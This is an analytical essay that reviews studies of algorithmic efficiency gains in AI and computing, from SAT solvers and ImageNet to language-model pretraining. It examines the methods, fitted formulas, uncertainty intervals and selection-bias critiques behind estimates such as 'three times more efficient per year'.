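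The gains also came in large, infrequent steps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. On average, researchers improved on the first method in a family only 1.44 times. The maximum subarray problem, for example, is to find the unbroken stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first solution, in 1977, took n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Better methods soon reduced this to n², then n log n, and in 1982 to n. A program has to read every number at least once, so this kind of improvement could go no further. For a list of a million numbers, the total gain was a trillionfold, or about 250x a year over those five years. Averaged from 1977 to 2019, it was about 1.9x a year, which looks like an ordinary exponential rate even though there was no improvement in the last 37 years of that period.

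Grace's smooth curves don't necessarily contradict this. A chess program or a commercial solver combines many methods, and its rating or speed reflects many games or problems, so separate improvements can add up to a steady trend. But such improvements may become rarer. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families they already knew, and in later decades the share fell. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some methods may already have been optimal, that researchers may have made the easier discoveries first, or that they may have turned to approximate methods instead.

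They excluded approximate methods from their data, and training a neural network doesn't guarantee an exact answer, so their rates can't be applied to machine learning. Still, their results show how misleading a few famous successes can be.

### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured algorithmic progress in neural networks, as the solver tests had done for planning problems. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team won the ImageNet competition in 2012. AlexNet sorts photographs from ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million training images, into categories.

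1. They trained a copy of AlexNet for 90 passes, or epochs, through the training images. It reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which means that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images.
2. They trained later designs from scratch on the same images, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and noted how many epochs each design needed to match AlexNet. For the newest design, EfficientNet, its developers supplied the figure.
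3. They multiplied the number of epochs by the number of images and the operations per image to get the training compute.

The number of images is the same for every design, so it cancels out of the comparison. AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, and 90 × 0.77 = 69.3. EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, and 4 × 0.39 = 1.56. The ratio is about 44. These are the designs that set a new record for efficiency:

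| Design | Year | Epochs needed | Billion operations per image | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Hernandez and Brown calculated that efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown 1.68x a year, the rate Amodei later quoted. Most researchers they spoke to found the gains surprisingly high and regular. The gains look less regular to me. The table has only six entries, and none of the several designs from 2015 and 2016 in the study needed less compute than GoogLeNet. The best efficiency therefore did not change from 2014 to 2017, then improved almost fivefold within a year.

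The total also depends on small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, so almost a third of its training went into the last 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30x instead of 44x. For every design except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly training reduces the size of its adjustments, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

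Other choices lowered the 44x estimate. The copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial settings than the original, and the later designs aimed at much higher accuracy than the test required. Hernandez and Brown think that 44x is an underestimate overall, mainly because their measurement starts only once a network has reached the target, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up 2011 methods.

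They supplemented the main result with shorter comparisons:

| Task | Older and newer system | Compute multiplier | Time between them | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at ResNet-50's accuracy | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b1 | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
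| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

Each row compares only two systems, and two dates cannot show whether progress was exponential. The two translation results also share an endpoint, so they are hardly independent. The Dota figure would compound to more than 15,000x a year, but part of the saving in compute came from not having to adapt during training. OpenAI trained the original system for ten months while the game's makers kept changing the rules and OpenAI's engineers kept changing the network, whereas the rerun trained the finished design from scratch. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota rates reflect the work of single research groups over short periods, so they aren't comparable with the image-recognition trend.

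### Saving experience instead of compute

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and every step it takes produces a sample of experience. Samples are easy to collect in a video game but much harder to collect with a real robot, which can be slow or break. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used training curves from published papers to measure how many samples successive methods needed to reach a fixed score.

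On a set of 57 Atari games, the number of samples needed to reach a target score halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score. For simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact data on the robot's position and movement, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images, though the image-based tasks had a shorter history.

These results do not measure savings in compute, because a program can learn more from each sample by processing it more often. Researchers retuned Rainbow, an Atari method, to do this and improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold on a smaller set of games. One retuned version used 32 times as much compute per sample, so total compute may well have risen.

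Dorner also measured performance on a fixed training budget, which few of these early studies did. Among programs that trained on 200 million frames per game, the best median score doubled about every 23 months. Without that limit, it doubled every 12 months. The score is zero for random play and 100% for a professional human tester, so doubling has a definite meaning, but Dorner doubts that a program with twice the score is twice as good in any useful sense. The trend lines rest on few data points, so they only suggest exponential growth at a fixed number of samples. They don't establish it at fixed training compute, because some of the growth may have come from larger networks or repeated use of the same samples.

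Exponential curves fitted many of the records well, but progress was uneven. Atari methods barely improved in 2016. In 2017 researchers introduced methods that predict the whole range of possible future rewards instead of only the average, and a burst of improvements followed. For every published result, Dorner plotted the best score to date, so periods without progress lowered the estimated rate. Fitting only the record-breaking results sometimes gave much shorter doubling times despite long periods of stagnation.

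The trends cannot continue indefinitely either. On one simulated walking task, the fitted curve implies that a program would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. Dorner considers this almost certainly impossible and expects the exponential trend to break down "rather soon" on tasks that already need few samples.

### A fitted trend for ImageNet, and the choice of target

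Two years after the AlexNet result, Erdil and Besiroglu returned to ImageNet with a different method. They retrained nothing. They collected the published accuracy, estimated training compute, amount of training data and publication year of 124 models, and fitted a formula to all of them at once:

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the benchmark example above, c depends on compute and the year, and d depends on the number of training images and the year. Accuracy now means that the model's first guess is right. The fitted compute term is

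c = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

with compute measured as a multiple of AlexNet's. One year of better methods adds 0.159 to c. To get the same increase from compute alone, ln(compute) must rise by 0.159/0.154, or about 1.03, which means using about 2.8 times as much. That would halve compute requirements about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month figure is the average they obtained by refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data.

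They also estimated that algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and about 42% of the improvement from AlexNet to a much larger later model that used more data. Grace had found a similar balance between software and hardware in chess and Go.

The estimated rate depends on the target accuracy. According to the fitted formula, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months. The halving time is 6.7 months for 80% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. At the last rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200,000 a year.

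This happens because accuracy in the formula is the product of two terms that are both below 1, so it can never exceed σ(d), however much compute a developer uses. With ImageNet's own training images, the fitted values put this ceiling at about 86% for methods from 2012 and 88% for methods from 2022. This small rise hardly affects the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy, which is far below both ceilings. But 84% is close to the 2012 ceiling, where even a tiny gain in accuracy takes a huge amount of compute, so a slightly higher ceiling saves a great deal of compute. The 2012 methods cannot reach 88% with any amount of compute, so a compute multiplier no longer has a clear meaning at that target.

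Some earlier studies also found faster progress on harder or larger problems. Grace found that solving speed improved by 9% a year on SAT problems that initially took less than a second, and by 24% on those that took more than 100 seconds. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improved faster for larger inputs. But progress isn't always faster for harder targets. In Dorner's Atari data, the number of samples needed to match DQN, a program from 2015, halved every 11 months, while the number needed to match the stronger C51, from 2017, halved every 18 months. The record for matching C51 had changed only once in three years, so the slower rate may partly reflect a lack of data.

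Erdil and Besiroglu give the low target as one reason why Hernandez and Brown found slower progress, but their own figures suggest that it explains little of the gap. At AlexNet's accuracy of roughly 60% of first guesses right, their formula still gives a halving time of less than eight months, about half of the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured. They also argue that retraining an old network with modern software makes it look better than it was, which would understate progress. The two results may not conflict, since 16 months is well inside the fitted estimate's 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

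### Selected tasks and untested shapes

Even without the extreme cases, annual gains range from about 1.2x for SAT solvers to 1.7x for AlexNet-level image recognition and 4x for translation. An average of these numbers would mean little, because nobody chose the tasks at random. Hernandez and Brown say all of their tasks had attracted heavy investment and shown large, generally acknowledged progress. Dorner chose popular benchmarks and notes that popularity probably correlates with sustained progress. Grace advises treating many such estimates "as being optimistic rather than representative". In one set of SAT problems that a researcher had picked to show how fast solvers had improved, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. The average gain in the SAT competitions was far smaller.

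The long, apparently steady record of progress in mixed-integer programming may depend heavily on the test used. Hernandez and Brown extended Grace's account and found that solver speed had doubled every 13 months over 21 years. They point out that the head of a company that sells such solvers designed the benchmark and did the analysis, and that averaging over many problems helps smooth the trend. A later study by Koch and colleagues, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, ran old and new solvers on old and new computers. It found that the algorithms became about 50 times as fast on these problems between 2001 and 2020. At one doubling every 13 months, a 50-fold gain would have taken about six years.

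The evidence for a constant rate is weaker than the evidence for fast progress. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate only because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year's efficiency separately. They warned that "our data is simply not sufficiently high quality" to show whether the pace really was constant. Hernandez and Brown, who had far fewer data points, declined to say whether their trend would continue. They thought rising investment had probably helped to sustain it, with private funding for AI start-ups growing from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018.

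Later work has replaced several of these estimates. For chess, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski which found that hardware had mattered about twice as much as software, whereas Grace had estimated that they mattered about equally. The 16-month figure for ImageNet is still a valid measurement for one target, but given the wider fit, it is a poor estimate of progress in image recognition as a whole. For language, studies that fit trends to many models have replaced the comparisons between two translation systems.

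## The trend in language-model pretraining since 2012

The common estimate that language-model training becomes about three times as efficient every year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fitted one formula to published results, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for ImageNet. Anson Ho also led the later study that produced the capability index.

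The results came from 226 papers and 25 evaluations the team ran itself. Each model had a perplexity score on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, three standard collections of English text. Of roughly 410 models, 231 had all the information the formula needs. The researchers kept at most three models per paper so that a few papers would not dominate. They also excluded models that used distillation, pruning or text retrieval, because they expected these to scale differently. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans a factor of about 100 million.

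### A scaling law with a time term

The formula predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its publication date:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly each error shrinks as the model or the dataset grows. The constants a and b set how quickly each error shrinks over time when N and D stay the same, so they represent algorithmic progress. A and B differ between the three text collections, while the other constants are the same for all three. The general version of the formula also has an irreducible loss E, but Ho and colleagues set it to zero because they could not estimate it precisely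 from their data.

One year of progress multiplies the data term by e^−b. A developer could get the same reduction by making the dataset e^(b/β) times as large, so effective data grows at a logarithmic rate of b/β a year. Effective model size grows at a/α in the same way. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two rates add up, and the halving time is

ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

The revised paper gives a = −0.001, α = 0.083, b = 0.038 and β = 0.030. Effective data therefore grows at a continuous rate of 0.038/0.030 ≈ 1.27 a year, and effective model size hardly changes. The two rates add up to about 1.25, so methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year and the compute needed halves every 6.6 months. The paper's own median differs slightly, at 6.1 months, because it comes from refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data.

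With the model size and dataset fixed, a year of progress cuts the data term by less than 4%. This corresponds to a large gain in efficiency only because the loss responds so weakly to extra data. Doubling the dataset cuts the same term by about 2%. The headline rate is thus the ratio of two small and uncertain numbers, b (90% interval 0.017 to 0.082) and β (0.020 to 0.050).

Ho and colleagues estimate from the same fit that, at constant compute, one year of better methods lowers perplexity by around 10%. That is a much smaller improvement than "three times a year" might suggest.

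In this fit, nearly all of the progress comes from using data more efficiently. But Ho later wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to more efficient use of parameters, though the estimate of total progress was more stable.

### An eight-month halving time with several intervals

Ho and colleagues published a first version in March 2024 and a revised version at the NeurIPS conference later that year. In 2026 Ho listed the result again in a table of estimates. Comparing the figures side by side resolves their apparent inconsistency. The annual gains in the first four rows are converted from the published halving times.

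| Source of the estimate | Halving time in months | Interval in months | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
| First version, ten best fits pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9x (1.6x to 256x) |
| Revised version, preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 3.9x (2.1x to 12x) |
| Revised version, all formulas pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 3.0x (1.4x to 133x) |
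| Ho's 2026 table | about 8 | about 2 to 22 | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |

Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data, corrected errors, and changed how they pooled the results. The first version combined the ten best fits, which could include the same formula several times with different settings, while the revised version took one fit from each formula. In the abstract, they replaced the 95% interval for the preferred formula (5 to 14 months) with the wider, pooled 90% interval (2 to 22 months).

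The 2026 figures match the revised abstract after conversion to annual gains. A halving time of 22 months is a gain of 1.5x a year, and two months is 64x. Ho's table labels this a 95% interval and the abstract labels it 90%, while the revised paper uses both labels for the pooled range. Rounding matters at the fast end, since a halving time of 1.7 months, which rounds to two, would give 133x. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt rates that fast. The slow end is easier to believe, and its 22-month halving time is only slightly shorter than the two-year doubling time usually given for hardware.

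The researchers also tried a simpler check that does not use the formula. They picked an older model, found later models with about the same perplexity, and drew a line through the compute each had used. In the revised version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 11.7 months, and for ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months. These are gains of about 2.0x and 1.7x a year, well below the main estimate. In the first version, three such lines had given halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months. The researchers preferred the formula because each line used only a handful of models.

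### How much came from compute

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 7.5 months, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 reduces it by a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues estimate that actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for a little under 60% of that growth (6 of 10.3 factors of ten).

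The 22,000x is an extrapolation of the annual rate. No comparison in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000x. Ho and colleagues point out that such a comparison could hardly exist, because few early researchers trained language models with large amounts of compute. They also warn that their work is not good evidence that a developer could match a very large model with an extremely small one by applying every modern method. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to trace the full 22,000x to individual innovations and could not account for all of it.

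They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each cause contributed to the improvement in perplexity itself. This technique adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement between the pairs of models they compared, and better methods for 5–40%.

The contribution of better methods was smaller in later comparisons. It was 44% between a 2012 recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and a 2016 model of a related type. It was 24% between the same 2012 network and GPT-3, and 7% between a 2018 transformer, the design that most language models now use, and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because compute grew faster from about 2018, since their fits show no slowdown in algorithmic progress after that date. These percentages depend on the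 same fitted constants as the halving time, so any mistake in separating compute from methods affects both.

### An exponential shape by assumption

The factors e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) and e^(−b(Y − Y₀)) make effective model size and effective data change by a constant percentage every year. The preferred formula therefore cannot show a slowdown, a plateau or a jump, and neither can the ImageNet formula.

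There are signs that progress jumped at least once, with the transformer, introduced in 2017. Ho and colleagues added a separate factor for transformers and estimated a compute multiplier of 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. They also tried to measure progress among the other designs alone, which would have shown whether there was a steady trend apart from the transformer, but this left about half the data and the result was too noisy to use.

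The researchers also tested whether the rate changed at the start of a given year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 separately. The median rate was always faster after the chosen date, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but noted that the test had too little statistical power to rule out smaller changes.

The researchers chose the preferred formula by cross-validation, leaving out each model in turn, fitting a formula to the rest and predicting the missing model's loss. They did this for 15 formulas, each with six strengths of a penalty that keeps the fitted constants small. The table gives the lowest average squared errors from the revised version for several of these formulas and for two others that the researchers added for comparison.

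| Form of progress | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| Constant annual rates, the preferred formula | 0.0468 |
| Constant annual rates that differ between text collections | 0.0422 |
| One constant annual rate for both terms | 0.0457 |
| Constant annual rates, with different exponents for transformers | 0.0438 |
| Constant annual rates, with exponents that also change over time | 0.0461 |
| Only the exponents change over time | 0.0514 |
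| No progress over time, with different exponents for transformers | 0.0567 |
| No progress over time | 0.0629 |

The best formula had a separate rate of progress for each text collection. Ho and colleagues preferred a simpler one because it predicted nearly as well and gave a single rate. They also say it did better than the three formulas with different or changing exponents. This was narrowly true in the first version of the paper, but after the data corrections two of those three have slightly lower errors, though the original claim remains in the text. The differences are small, but if transformers have different exponents from older designs, the compute they save depends on the scale of training and is not a constant multiple.

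The comparison is good evidence that a model's date helps to predict its loss, even when its size and dataset are known. Part of the date's predictive value may come from the transformer, since a formula with no time trend but separate exponents for transformers closes more than a third of the gap between the "no progress" formula and the preferred one.

It is much weaker evidence for an exponential. Every formula with a good score contains a constant annual rate. None of the candidates lets efficiency rise in steps or level off, so cross-validation could not have selected such a shape. The test may also have been unfair to the one formula in which only the exponents change. As published, its exponents depend on the logarithm of the calendar year, which rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. They could change noticeably only if the constant multiplying that logarithm were large,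 and the penalty discourages large constants. This might explain why the error was 0.0514 without the penalty and about 0.064 with it.

Leaving out one model at a time is also an easy test to pass. The remaining data usually include models from just before and just after the missing one, and sometimes two others from the same paper. Models from the same paper tend to have similar prediction errors. A formula can do well on this test and still predict the following year's models poorly.

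### Compute and date rise together

A regression can estimate what would happen with a fixed amount of compute, but nobody held compute fixed when building these models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the study for general readers, acknowledges that larger training runs and better methods arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every developer uses the typical amount of compute for the year, that this amount grows 4.1x annually, as Gundlach and colleagues report for notable models, and that the loss falls by 10% a year. If the loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, larger training runs explain about two-thirds of that fall, and methods must become 2.0 times as efficient each year to explain the rest. If the exponent is 0.07 instead, compute explains nearly all of the fall, and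 methods become only 1.1 times as efficient each year. If it is 0.03, they become 8.2 times as efficient. All three combinations of exponent and efficiency growth predict exactly the same losses, so no amount of such data could show which one is right.

The real data are better than this because models from the same year differ greatly in size, which makes it possible to estimate how the loss responds to scale. But small errors in the exponents still lead to large errors in the estimated rate of progress.

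Another problem with calling the result a trend at constant compute is that D counts the tokens in the dataset, not the tokens processed during training. Many models train on their dataset several times, and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes, so two models with the same N and D can use very different amounts of compute. When the researchers replaced D with the number of tokens processed, the median halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22 months. When they also assumed a single pass wherever the number was unknown, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. They prefer dataset size because repeated passes bring diminishing returns. Adjusting for those diminishing returns gave median halving times of 3.4 and 5.8 months.

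The publication date also reflects anything else that changed over the years, including how researchers tested their models. In one experiment, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. If perplexity falls 10% a year, that is almost four years of progress. The yearly reduction in loss from longer context, meaning more preceding text for each prediction, may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. About 13% of the models had trained on the text used to test them. Ho and colleagues think most of these differences add noise but don't create the trend. When they used only models that had trained on a benchmark's training text and not on its test text, the halving time was 5.7 months, close to the main result.

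### Developers choose how much compute to use

The fit relies on differences between models from the same year, so it matters why those models differ. Whitfill (2025) raised this problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula implies that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but some have better methods, and developers choose the size of their datasets and training runs after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. The data do not record the quality of the methods, so the estimated effect of scale can include some of the effect of better methods.

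A company with strong data engineering may also have strong researchers, so the developers with the best methods could easily be the ones that use the most data. Their models would do well for both reasons, but the fit would attribute the whole advantage to data. The estimate of the exponent β would then be too high and the estimate of b too low, so b/β would understate algorithmic progress.

The bias goes the other way if developers with better methods use less data. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has much better methods than its competitor xAI and only wants to release the leading model, which it can do after training on a modest dataset. xAI trains on a larger dataset, but its weaker methods cancel out the advantage, so the extra data seems to bring little benefit. The estimate of β is then too low, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high.

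Whitfill proved these two results for a simplified formula with only the data term, under mild assumptions such as datasets growing over time. He then used simulations to measure how large the bias could be. He took dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and set the true logarithmic rate of progress at 0.45 a year, about half their estimate. He randomly varied the quality of each model's methods, tried different correlations between that quality and dataset size, and ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation.

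| Correlation between quality and dataset size | Estimated logarithmic rate | Equivalent annual gain |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.165 | 1.2x |
| 0 (no bias) | 0.45 | 1.6x |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 2.5x |

With a correlation of −0.5, the regression produces roughly the rate Ho and colleagues found, even though the true rate is half as high. Whitfill's online summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives an error of up to 4x in either direction across the full range of correlations. The size of these errors depends on how much the quality of methods varies within a year, which Whitfill had to assume.

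The direction of this bias in the real data is unknown, but Whitfill offers speculative evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Experiments that vary the size of the dataset while keeping the method the same are free of the bias, and they put β at about 0.37. The first version of Ho and colleagues' paper puts it at about 0.04. Since the logarithmic rate of progress is b/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes that rate about nine times lower. If that were correct, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months, and methods would become about 1.13 times as efficient each year.

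Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch and suggested that their data cover the wrong range to settle it. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

Selection is also unlikely to explain the whole difference, even in Whitfill's simplified formula. The formula divides the observed average annual fall in the loss between larger datasets and better methods. If β were 0.37, datasets growing by only about 12% a year would account for all of the fall, and any faster growth would imply that methods had become worse. Training datasets almost certainly grew faster than that between 2012 and 2023, so the factor of nine looks too large. The simple check against Megatron-LM also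 suggests that the factor is too large. It needs no estimate of β and gives a halving time for compute requirements of about a year, though it is based on very few models.

Ho accepted the criticism in his 2026 newsletter. He agreed that the assumption of equal methods across developers is "clearly false", and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But he still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, because different kinds of studies have found similar rates, the figures are consistent with work on computer vision and with Amodei's estimate, and the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b implies a gain of 2–5x a year.

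The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the pretraining estimates Ho lists come from observing existing models, and Whitfill argues that almost all studies of this kind share the same problem. The GPT-3 comparison is more useful because the two models used about the same amount of training compute. However, converting the difference in their MMLU scores into a compute multiplier requires knowing how those scores change with compute, which Epoch AI estimates from other GPT models. Newer GPT models probably used better methods as well as more compute. If so, the calculation attributes too much of the improvement to compute, and 2–5x is an underestimate.

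Whitfill suggests two ways to avoid the bias. Researchers could assign methods or compute at random in an experiment, or look for an outside event that changed how much compute some developers had without changing the quality of their methods.

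## Studies that combine many benchmarks

The estimate that language-model training becomes about three times as efficient every year covers models up to 2023 and is based on perplexity, which misses most of the gains from post-training. Benchmark scores reflect those gains, but a single benchmark is informative for only a year or two, because at first almost every model scores close to zero and later the best models get nearly everything right. Researchers have therefore combined many benchmarks into one measure, or compared hundreds of models on one benchmark during the years when it was informative.

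### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper in which Ho and colleagues built the capability index, uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 179 × 38 = 6,802 possible scores are missing. To compare models tested on different benchmarks, the researchers use the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function, C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The formula gives a score of 50% when C equals D.

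Models tested on several benchmarks connect those benchmarks to one another. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 4, and A has a difficulty of 1.0. An old model scores 50% on A, so its capability is also 1.0. A later model scores 88% on A, which puts its capability at 1.5, and 12% on B, which puts B's difficulty at 2.0. A recent model that was never tested on A scores 88% on B, so its capability is 2.5. The oldest and newest models have no benchmark in common, but we can still calculate that their capabilities differ by 1.5.

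In the real fit, the slopes and difficulties are also unknown, so Ho and colleagues used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. They also set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, because otherwise countless scales would have fitted equally well.

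This calculation uses neither dates nor compute. That is an advantage over the formulas for ImageNet and perplexity, which assumed a constant yearly rate. Ho and colleagues still found that the best available capability rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When they repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median was 0.54. The estimates also show the faster growth after April 2024, with the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, the same procedure detected accelerations in an average of 38% of simulated datasets that contained none, so this break would be weak evidence on its own.

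The fitted relationship between the index and METR's time horizon explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Under the index's fit, a rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

Ranking models by a single number assumes that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything, which is often roughly true. But on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its estimated capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models fell short of the prediction and Gemini models beat it. Among the newest models, Epoch AI's rescaled index put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 in September 2026, but Fable 5.1 led by 167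 to 164 on software engineering alone. The number does not include price or speed. It also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since splitting one into two similar halves would double its weight.

### From capability to a compute multiplier

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues added training compute and release dates. They assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods. Because compute and methods improved together, the researchers took k from the three Llama families behind the earlier figure of 0.168, with four models in each. Within a family Meta used the same methods and data at different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute.

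With k fixed at 0.168, b = C − k × ln F measures the quality of each model's methods. Among models that were the most capable at their release, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would require ln F to rise by 0.297/0.168 ≈ 1.77, which means using about e^1.77 ≈ 6 times as much compute. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

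The 0.297 is how much capability would rise in a year if training compute, F, stayed the same. Given the link between capability and time horizon, the horizon would then triple each year. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year, and compute growing about 4.5x a year would account for the remaining 0.25. That growth rate is close to the fivefold growth that Bengio and colleagues report.

Ho and colleagues tried several alternatives. In one, they followed the models with the highest b at release, whatever their size, instead of the most capable ones. In others, they included models distilled from larger ones, estimated k from every model with known compute, or fitted compute and date in a single regression.

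| Approach | k | Gain in capability at fixed compute, per year | Compute multiplier, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.168 | 0.30 (0.1 to 0.5) | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Main estimate, models with the highest b | 0.168 | – | 9x (3x to 40x) |
| Distilled models included | 0.163 | 0.3 (0.0 to 0.5) | 5x |
| k from all models | 0.22 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) |
| k from all models, models with the highest b | 0.22 | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.34) | 3.5x (2.6x to 4.8x) |
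| Compute and date in one regression | about 0.12 | 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) | 20x (7x to 40x) |

The paper doesn't state the k of 0.12 in the last row, but that value follows from the other two figures. A k estimated from all models is probably too high, because newer models had better methods as well as more compute, and the fitted line attributes the gains from both to compute. The single regression has to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, although compute grew as methods improved. Whitfill's objection about developers choosing their own compute also applies fully to this regression.

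Estimates of the gain at fixed compute agree much better than the multipliers do. Their central values run from 0.21 to 0.37 units a year, less than a factor of two, while the multipliers run from 2.7x to 20x. The multiplier is e^(gain/k), so a modest error in k becomes a large error in the multiplier. The main method gives 4x a year with the Llama 2 family's k of 0.20, and 20x with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. The index therefore gives a better idea of how fast models improve at fixed compute than of how much compute each year's methods save, although the main estimate of the fixed-compute gain still has a fivefold range.

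### Gains at a fixed training budget

An appendix to the same paper measures fixed-budget progress without an estimate of k. The researchers picked a training budget at which some model had once been at the frontier, then collected later models whose budgets were within a factor of √2 of it. They kept the models that beat all earlier ones in the group and, if at least three remained, fitted a straight line to their capability over time. They did this for 19 budgets.

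| Training budgets (FLOP) | Number of budgets | Models at each | Gain in capability per year, from smallest budget to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.8 × 10²³ | 3 | 6 to 7 | 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 |
| 3.5 to 8.9 × 10²³ | 4 | 6 to 7 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 1.1 to 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 4 to 10 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 |
| 1.8 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 5 to 9 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 3 | 1.2, 1.2 |

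The median is 0.4 units a year, somewhat above the main estimate of 0.30. At that pace, the time horizon would grow 4.4-fold a year with no increase in training compute. This is the most direct available evidence that performance at fixed training compute has improved quickly, but it is weaker than the count of 19 results suggests, because neighbouring groups share many of their models and at most seven of the 19 cover separate ranges of compute. The two highest values, both 1.2, may well come from the same three models.

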